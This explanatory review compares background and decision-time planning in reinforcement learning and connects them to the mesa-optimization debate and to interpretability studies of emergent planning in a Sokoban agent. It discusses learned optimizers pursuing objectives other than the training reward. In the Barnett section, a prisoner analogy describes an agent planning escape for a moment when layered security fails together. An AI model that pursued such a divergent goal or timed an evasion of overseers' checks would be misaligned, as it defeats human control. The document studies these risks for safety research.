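Alver and Precup give three reasons for the success of modern decision-time planning: better planning methods, values trained only on real experience, and the ability to improve on the learned policy at test time. Only the third follows directly from when the agent plans. The second is a design choice, and MuZero, for example, uses search results in its value targets for Atari. The study compares only the rewards the agents earned, not their response times or how much experience they needed.

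### Can replay do the work of a model?

When the background agent trained only on real transitions, it was replaying stored experience and not using its model. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, had already asked what a learned model adds to replay. They call both replay and the use of a learned model "planning", because both use extra computation to improve an agent without new data.

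They argue that a perfect model adds nothing if the agent only uses it to simulate moves it has already made. If moving right from C once gave a reward of 1, replaying that move and simulating it produce the same update. An imperfect model should usually do no better than replay. To be useful, a model has to do something replay cannot, such as predict what will follow from a state the agent has never seen.

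Van Hasselt and colleagues tested this argument on 26 Atari games against SimPLe, an agent that trains its policy entirely on transitions from a learned model. SimPLe used 102,400 real interactions per game, about two hours of play, and 15.2 million simulated ones. Its inventors had found that it needed less experience than Rainbow DQN, a model-free agent that uses replay. Van Hasselt and colleagues made Rainbow replay more often, start replaying sooner and learn from rewards over 20 steps instead of 3. After 70,000 interactions, the modified Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score, and after 100,000 it was about 25% ahead, having replayed only 3.2 million transitions. It scored higher than SimPLe in 17 of the 26 games.

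The two agents also use different learning methods, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of replay versus simulation. It does show that SimPLe's apparent advantage depended on how its rival was set up. Models can still be useful when experience is scarce, since EfficientZero later led the two-hour Atari benchmark with a learned model.

Van Hasselt and colleagues also proved that, for a value function that is a weighted sum of features, uniform replay of whole episodes is stable, whereas a similar Dyna-style method can diverge. Their example has two states, a discount factor of 0.99 and no rewards, so the correct values are 0. The agent estimates the values as w for state 1 and 2w for state 2, and has to learn that w = 0. Suppose either state is equally likely to come next. The expected value of the next state is then 1.5w, and the average errors are

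state 1: 0.99 × 1.5w − w = 0.485w

state 2: 0.99 × 1.5w − 2w = −0.515w

Updates at state 1 push w away from 0. Updates at state 2 pull it back toward 0 with twice the weight, because the feature there is 2 instead of 1. If the planner updates both states equally often, w shrinks toward 0. If more than about 68% of its updates are at state 1, w grows without limit. The model is exact, so this divergence comes entirely from the planner's choice of states to update.

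Van Hasselt and colleagues concluded that models are probably more useful for choosing actions than for generating training data. In a maze with four rooms, an agent that searched ahead from its current state needed fewer steps the deeper it searched. If a faulty model predicts a shortcut that does not exist, an agent that uses the model only to choose its moves will walk there and discover the mistake, while an agent that trains on the prediction stores the mistake in its values. Their reasoning is an argument for decision-time planning, though they did not use the term.

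### Planning forward and planning backward

Van Hasselt and colleagues also suggested planning backward, with a model that predicts the previous state and action. When a backward model is wrong, the planner may update an imaginary state that the agent will never visit. This does less harm than giving a real state a misleading value, which is what happens when a forward model is wrong. In the four-room maze, a backward planner learned faster than a forward one. But without random moves, the forward planner caught up and matched replay after 2,000 episodes, while the backward planner ended up slightly worse.

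In *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment*, Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt (2020) studied when forward planning works better and when backward planning does. After each real move, their backward planner predicts a state s̃ that could have led to the state s whose value has just changed. It then moves the value of s̃ toward r + γV(s), where r is the predicted reward for moving from s̃ to s. This resembles prioritized sweeping, except that the agent learns to predict predecessors instead of keeping a list of them.

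One study varied the structure of small environments and measured the error in the estimated values. Backward planning worked better where many states lead into a few, and forward planning worked better where a few states lead to many. The advantage switched as one structure was changed into the other, whether the planners had exact or learned models. This makes sense because when many states lead into one, new information about that state matters to all its predecessors. When one state can lead to many others, a backward update passes back information from only one of them.

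Another weakness of backward models is that they depend on the agent's policy. Suppose squares X and Y both always lead to Z. If the agent passes through X three times as often as Y, a correct backward model assigns a probability of 0.75 to the agent having reached Z from X. If the agent later starts to prefer Y, the model becomes wrong even though the maze has not changed. Van Hasselt and colleagues suspected that this was why their backward planner did worse late in training.

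Both directions improve stored values, so both are background planning. In the textbook's terms, Chelu and colleagues studied search control, the choice of which states to update.

### How much to search before each move

In *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow*, Moerland, Deichler and colleagues (2020) varied how long an agent plans before each move. Their agent works like AlphaZero and has an exact model. They fixed the total time for planning, training and acting, so an agent that planned longer before each move took fewer real steps and had fewer examples to learn from.

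| Task | Total time | Best number of simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 500 seconds | 8 |
| MountainCar | 150 minutes | 32 |
| RaceCar (driving to a ball) | 270 minutes | 32 |

In RaceCar, the agent completed 750 episodes with 16 simulations per move, 332 with 32, and 93 with 128. With 16 simulations, its policy settled early into worse behaviour, probably because short searches produced unreliable examples. With 128, the policy developed much as it did with 32, but training ran out of time.

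Moerland and colleagues place these results on a scale from model-free learning, with no search, to exhaustive search, with no learning. Hamrick and colleagues also found that too many simulations could hurt, but their agents' models contained errors. In these experiments the model was perfect, so long searches hurt because of the time they took. The best numbers of simulations are rough estimates, since each result averages only three runs and the other settings were almost the same for every search length. They also depend on the problem. For example, AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move for chess.

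### Learning when to plan

All these agents followed a fixed rule about when to plan. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained an agent to decide whether to call a decision-time planner or act immediately on a stored policy. The stored policy was trained by imitation and was reliable only in situations like those in its training data.

The agent's task is to reach a goal as quickly as possible, and planning takes time. Acting on the stored policy costs 1 unit per move. Making and carrying out a plan of k moves costs

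αk + k

where α is the planning time per move. If α is 0.5, a four-move plan costs 6 units, so it is worthwhile only if the stored policy would need more than six moves to get equally far. To judge this, the agent looks at how uncertain the stored policy is, its distance from the goal and its own recent choices. The uncertainty comes from a group of networks that each propose an action. In continuous control, for example, it is higher the more their proposals differ.

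Across five navigation and motion-planning environments, this agent reached its goals sooner than agents that always planned or never planned. In another experiment, Labiosa and Hanna also trained the stored policy to copy the planner. As the policy improved, the agent called the planner less often and eventually stopped. From then on it took its actions straight from the stored policy, as a background planner does, though the policy had been learned partly from earlier decision-time planning.

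## How arguments about mesa-optimization used or ignored the terms

Labiosa and Hanna's agent learned when to call a planner, but people had written the planner. Researchers in AI safety have asked whether training could produce a planner that nobody wrote. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual terms for discussing this question. Much of its argument is about whether a system does its computing before or after it meets a particular situation, but the paper never uses the terms "background planning" or "decision-time planning" and does not cite Sutton and Barto's textbook.

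### Optimizers that produce optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. Planning algorithms qualify because they search through plans. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, also qualifies because it searches through possible settings of the network's parameters.

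Something can produce good results without being an optimizer. A bottle cap runs no search, but it keeps water in a bottle because the person who designed it searched for a design that would.

Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer. In most training it is the only optimizer, but if it produces a network that runs its own search, that network is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). The base optimizer selects networks by a base objective, such as the reward in a game. The mesa-optimizer ranks its options by a mesa-objective, which no programmer specified and which may differ from the base objective.

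Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching doors, and every door in its training mazes is red. It could learn to look for doors or for red things, and both would earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to look for red things would competently go to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment problem" for the task of matching the mesa-objective to the base objective. They described their work as speculative and thought that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

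### Searching during training or at run time

To explain why training might produce a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, counting one bit each time a search halves the set of possibilities. In the corridor from the first section, picking the one successful sequence from the eight possible three-move sequences takes three bits. The base optimizer can do this work during training, by building in good habits, or the trained network can do it when the situation arises.

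They compare the two options in a simple model. The base optimizer has P bits to spend, and the agent will face N situations that each need a completely different policy. Building a network that can search with x bits at run time uses up f(x) of the budget. The base optimizer has to spread the rest over all N situations, whereas the network can apply its x bits in full to whichever situation it is in. Each situation therefore gets a total of

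(P − f(x))/N + x

and the base optimizer chooses the x that makes this as large as possible. Suppose that P is 100 and f(x) is x²:

| Number of situations, N | Best x | Bits per situation | Bits per situation with no run-time search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

With two situations, search adds almost nothing to what habits achieve. With 20, the base optimizer does best when it puts its whole budget into building the search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and say that many of its assumptions are questionable. The assumption that situations have nothing in common particularly favours search, since real training often produces habits that work in many situations.

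Search can also be the more compact solution, because a general method for finding a path is short and works in any maze, while a list of every turn in a long maze is long. A training process that favors simple networks might therefore find a general search even if it trains on only one maze. A penalty on computing time has the opposite effect, because it leads the base optimizer to work out useful habits in advance.

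Sutton and Barto give much the same reasons as Hubinger and colleagues for choosing between background and decision-time planning, but they leave the choice to a designer. Hubinger and colleagues ask which kind of planning a training process would produce without anyone intending it.

### Why a base optimizer is not a background planner

The distinction between base optimizer and mesa-optimizer does not match the one between background planning and decision-time planning, because a base optimizer can work without the model of the environment that background planning needs. A network that learns only from real moves has a base optimizer, but its training involves no planning. In Dreamer, gradient descent is the base optimizer, and training the actor on imagined trajectories is background planning.

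Hubinger and colleagues also assume that training ends, and they say that the agent's actions no longer depend directly on the base objective after that. Dyna has no such end point, since it keeps correcting its stored values for as long as it runs. They add that a table can never be a mesa-optimizer if it learns the right output for each input separately. Dyna-Q's table is of this kind, no matter how much planning was used to compute its values.

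The second half of the translation works better, but only in one direction. A mesa-optimizer that predicts the results of its actions and searches for the best action is doing decision-time planning, but not every decision-time planner is a mesa-optimizer, because Sutton and Barto's definition applies whether the search was learned or programmed.

### Search written by hand

Hubinger and colleagues discuss several systems that search because people built them to. They describe AlphaZero's tree search as an optimizer that its designers made explicitly, so the finished system does some of its optimizing during play. They suggest that an ordinary deep Q-network would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally to play chess well. KLENT has since learned several board games without a hand-written search in training, but its results don't show whether its network searches internally.

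Hubinger and colleagues' most concrete example is TreeQN, a Q-learning agent whose network contains a tree search over predicted latent states. TreeQN is an optimizer by design, but they use it to show what a learned optimizer might look like, since a sufficiently flexible Q-network could in principle learn a similar algorithm on its own.

They also suggest that hand-written search could make systems safer. A network that already has a powerful search gains less from learning another one. Designers could also directly train the objective that the search uses, for instance by training a model to predict the reward. This would not guarantee safety, because many reward predictors can agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere.

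The paper uses the term "mesa-optimizer" slightly inconsistently. Hubinger and colleagues first present hand-written search as a way to reduce the benefit of mesa-optimizers, but later call a system with such a search a mesa-optimizer itself. A system like MuZero could therefore count as a mesa-optimizer or not. The practical question about its objective is the same either way, because its search relies on rewards and values that a network has learned to predict.

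### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), a response to the work on mesa-optimizers, Abram Demski objected that the word "optimizer" covers two different kinds of process, selection and control. A selection process tries out options, gets a score for each and outputs one. Only the final output matters, and trying one option does not change how good the others are. A control process gets just one attempt. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which follows a single path and cannot go back and try a different turn.

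The definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization* covers only selection. Demski did not want to replace it with a single correct definition, but he thought it excluded some powerful systems by leaving out control. A plant, for example, achieves complicated things in a complicated environment without any apparent search.

Demski uses neither of the textbook's terms in his post, and his own pair, selection and control, does not match them. He describes a chess program as a controller with a selection process inside it. Every move in the real game counts, but the program chooses each one by trying many moves in a search, which is decision-time planning. He also describes using a physics simulation to train a network to control a robot. Selection there happens before the controller acts, which makes it background planning. Both kinds of planning are therefore selection used for control, and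 they differ in when the selection happens.

Demski considered defining selection as offline optimization and control as online optimization. He thought this was the best definition so far, but rejected it because evolution selects organisms while they live. The definition would also clash with *Algorithms for Decision Making*, which calls tree search from the current state an online method. By Demski's test, the search inside a chess program is offline, since only the move it returns matters and a bad simulated game does no harm.

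His distinction is useful for describing errors in a model. A search can only find what is best according to its model, but how well the controller does depends on the actual world. A decision-time planner whose model is out of date can therefore select well and still control poorly, as it does when it walks into the wall in the blocked corridor.

The missile is harder to classify with either set of terms. Demski supposes that it tracks its target with a simple world model and calculates its steering from a formula, without comparing alternatives, though he is not sure how real missiles work. Such a missile is not an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. However, it uses a model to compute one action for its current state, so it seems to fit the textbook's broad idea of planning, which would make it a decision-time planner that does not search.

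In 2020 Demski applied the same distinction to trained networks in *Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control*. A mesa-searcher has learned to search, while a mesa-controller steers toward some outcome without necessarily searching. In the discussion of his first post, he pointed out that a mesa-controller might have an explicit model and an explicit objective, as the missile does, yet use very little computation. In that case, limiting how long a network can compute would not prevent it from learning to pursue the wrong goal.

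Part of this debate concerned networks that improve at a task after training has fixed their weights. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. A recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, can learn to try the options first and then keep choosing the best one. Some researchers described this as a learning algorithm that had emerged inside the network. A commenter on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* replied that the network's policy simply depended on what it had observed so far, and that the result provided almost no evidence of learned search.

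In the textbook's terms, the objection is that a stored policy can respond differently after each payoff without planning, if the state includes the history of observations. Another participant pointed to an experiment meant to test for more than this. The researchers suggested that their network had learned a model and evaluated its actions "at the time of decision-making through look-ahead planning", which describes decision-time planning without using the textbook's term.

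### A key-seeking network that does not search

Matthew Barnett makes a different objection in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019). He describes a simple network that learns by reinforcement to move around a maze with chests and keys. The network learns to go to the nearest key because doing so usually leads to reward. It can follow a wall until it sees a key and then head toward it, which requires little or no search. If keys stopped leading to reward, the network could competently pursue the wrong thing without being a mesa-optimizer.

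Barnett therefore preferred the term "malign generalization", which applies when a system behaves so badly in new situations that its designers would rather it had failed completely. He also doubted that people fit the definition of a mesa-optimizer, although Hubinger and colleagues use them as an example. He argued that people making a decision usually compare at most three or four alternatives, which come mainly from habit.

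Barnett's post uses neither "background planning" nor "decision-time planning", and his network does neither. It learned from real moves and acts by choosing the highest of its outputs, much as a model-free agent looks up actions in a table. The textbook's distinction is between two ways to use a model, so it does not cover agents without one. It also cannot separate safe agents from unsafe ones. Dreamer could learn to seek keys by training on imagined trajectories, and an agent that searches at decision time could seek them if its value function had learned to favour them.

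A commenter replying to Barnett uses three imagined prisoners to argue that planning at decision time might still matter for safety. Alice thinks about escape all day, Bob thinks about it for an hour a day, and Carol would leave only if she found an open door. Five independent layers of security that each work 90% of the time will hold Carol with a probability of 99.999%, but they may not hold Bob, because he can plan for a moment when all five fail together. Bob is therefore much closer to Alice as a security risk, even though he spends most of his day like Carol. By this argument, a network that runs on habit most of the time could still be dangerous if it sometimes searches for ways to reach a bad goal.

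A coauthor of the paper joined the discussion and was willing to drop the claim that such agents are optimizers. He wanted to keep the claim that an agent's goals can differ from the reward it was trained on. On this view, whether the agent searches matters less, although he still expected solutions to depend on a theory of how agents work internally.

### What Dreamer and MuZero can and cannot show

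The debate about mesa-optimizers often starts from an agent that acts as though it were looking ahead. Dreamer and MuZero can both act this way without having learned to search.

Dreamer does not simulate future outcomes when it acts. If it takes a detour to reach something valuable later, that behavior may come entirely from earlier training on simulated experience. Anyone who concluded from the detour that Dreamer was searching would be mistaking the result of background planning for decision-time planning.

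MuZero searches when it acts, but Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote the rules for growing the search tree and choosing a move, so its search is not evidence that training can produce a search procedure.

The examples so far can be sorted by asking what happens before the agent acts and what happens when it does:

| System | Planning before it acts | Computation when it acts | Origin of any search at that point |
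|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett's key-seeking network | None | Runs a learned policy | No search needed |
| Demski's missile | None needed | Applies a formula to a model's predictions | No search |
| Conventional chess program | None needed | Searches a tree | People wrote it |
| Dreamer | Trains on imagined trajectories | Runs a learned policy | No search by design |
| MuZero | Searches old positions again for training (in Reanalyse) | Searches a tree | People wrote it |

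However, a table that classifies systems by design covers only the algorithms that people wrote, and a neural network can contain others. Dreamer's policy network might have learned to compare a few possible futures internally, and so might MuZero's, in addition to the tree search around it. Hamrick and colleagues' Go agent still won many of its games with its tree search switched off. The score alone is not enough to determine whether it won them through good habits or some internal search.

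Hubinger and colleagues give some reasons to expect internal search in certain networks more than others. A network needs enough steps of computation to carry out a search, and memory helps because the network can store intermediate results and continue the search on the next step. Dreamer's memory is part of its world model. DreamerV2 trains that model separately from the policy, so the memory learns to predict what will happen, not to choose actions. Search is probably less likely to develop there as a result, though it still could.

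### A model-free agent that benefits from thinking time

To test whether training can produce planning, researchers needed an agent with no model and no hand-written search. Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind had published one, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), a few months before *Risks from Learned Optimization* appeared.

The DRC is a recurrent network whose memory is laid out like the game board, with a part for each square. The main version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. These passes, or ticks, give it time to compute, but the design does not require it to simulate moves or build a search tree. It learns a policy and a value function from real play by an ordinary model-free method.

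Guez and colleagues noted that most definitions of planning depend on how an agent works inside. They asked whether such a definition should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly, a question that applies directly to MuZero's policy network. They chose instead to look for three signs of planning in an agent's behaviour: handling many new situations, learning from relatively little data, and performing better with more time to think.

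Their main test was the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The levels had four boxes and varied enough that memorizing solutions would not help. The table shows the share of test levels each agent solved:

| Agent | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (a large standard image network) | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
| I2A (simulates futures with a learned model) | 21% | 84% |
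| Recurrent network without a board layout | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC (contains a tree search) | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network (contains dynamic programming) | 12% | 56% |

ATreeC comes from the same paper as TreeQN, which Hubinger and colleagues used as an example of a learned optimizer. Its built-in tree search did not help here, and the DRC, which has no such structure, solved far more levels. But the table is weak evidence that the DRC plans, because even the plain network eventually solved 92% of the levels. Learned habits may be enough to solve many Sokoban levels without planning.

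The third sign is more informative. When Guez and colleagues made the agent stand still at the start of a level while its network kept running, the agent solved considerably more levels, even though the board had not changed. A policy that only mapped each board to a move would not do better after waiting.

Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the agent for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) and measured when this ability appears. They define the "planning effect" as the improvement from eight extra steps of thinking. The effect emerged within the first 70 million steps of training, then kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, probably because the agent was learning to solve the medium levels without the extra steps.

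Waiting helps the agent, but this could be because it is searching or because it has learned a complicated set of habits that takes several passes through the network to produce an answer.

### Looking for plans inside the network

Thomas Bush and colleagues tried to decide between these explanations in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and used the textbook's term. They note that planning in reinforcement learning can mean using a model during training, for which they cite Sutton's 1991 paper on Dyna, or at decision time. They study only the second and use "planning" and "decision-time planning" interchangeably from then on.

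By their definition, an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if these plans influence what it does. The definition is broader than the textbook's because it does not require an explicit model, but narrower because it requires sequences of actions. That requirement would probably exclude Sutton and Barto's example of looking just one step ahead.

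Bush and colleagues trained a DRC with three layers and three ticks per move on 250 million transitions. They guessed that it might store a plan as two facts about each square of the board:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does;
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does.

Each fact has five possible values, the four directions and "never". Bush and colleagues looked for these facts with linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal activity. Each probe took the 32 numbers in the agent's memory for one square and scored each of the five values using one weight per number, for 160 weights in all. A probe this small can do little computing of its own, so its success suggests that the network already represents the fact.

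Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. Most squares have the value "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. They therefore scored each value separately and averaged the scores. The probes did far better than probes given only the board. Adding the neighbouring squares' memory to the input helped very little, which suggests that the agent stores each part of its plan at the matching square.

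Together, the predictions for all squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues could watch these paths develop from tick to tick. The agent appeared to extend them forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, working on several paths at once. In some levels it first formed an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked. When they gave the agent 15 extra ticks by making it wait for five steps, the paths became steadily better predictions of what it would later do.

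### Changing the plan to change the behaviour

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues edited the plans to check whether they affect the agent's actions. They built levels with a short route and a long one, in which the agent normally takes the short route. While the agent played, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the agent's memory of squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction where the long route begins. The edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

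One set of levels tested the agent's own path and another the path of a box. Each set had 25 hand-made levels, which became 200 with rotations and reflections. For comparison, Bush and colleagues made the same edits with patterns from untrained random probes, scaled to a similar size:

| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's path, trained probe | Box's path, random probe |
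|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Making the agent choose a worse route is a good test because it would not normally do so. Random edits still succeeded fairly often in several cases, and their results varied widely between probes, so the comparison is clearest in the third layer. There, the targeted edits redirected the agent in almost every level and the box in four out of five levels. In the examples Bush and colleagues examined, the agent's internal plan changed along with its behaviour.

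They also tested the agent every million transitions for the first 50 million of its training. The better the probes could read its plans, the more additional levels it solved when given five steps to think. This is what we would expect if the agent uses the extra time to improve its plans.

### Is the Sokoban agent a mesa-optimizer?

The evidence is strong for the first and third parts of Bush and colleagues' three-part definition. The probes find plans, and editing those plans changes what the agent does. The evidence for the second part, that the agent evaluates its plans, is weaker because it rests mainly on examples in which the agent seems to notice a problem and change its route.

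Hubinger and colleagues' stricter definition requires a mesa-optimizer to search for options that score high on an objective it explicitly represents, and the experiments did not test for such an objective. The agent might score its candidate routes by something like the number of boxes they bring to targets, or it might have learned rules for extending and dropping routes without scoring them. The results therefore give stronger support to the claim that a model-free agent can learn decision-time planning than to the claim that the agent is a mesa-optimizer.

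The agent also fits the textbook's term only imperfectly. Sutton and Barto describe a decision-time planner as starting afresh in each new state, but the DRC keeps its plan in memory and improves it over several moves, much like Monte Carlo tree search with a reused tree. Although it plans when it acts, its training involved no planning with a model. It therefore provides a case that neither Dreamer nor MuZero could, because its foresight does not come from background planning and nobody programmed its search.

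The network's design may have made this easier to learn and to detect, because its memory is laid out like the board and its repeated ticks give it time to extend a path. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a ResNet, which has no recurrent memory, and in a DRC that plays Mini PacMan. They also cite Jenner and colleagues (2024), who found signs of look-ahead in a chess-playing network but did not study planning more broadly. They consider it an open question whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan in this way.
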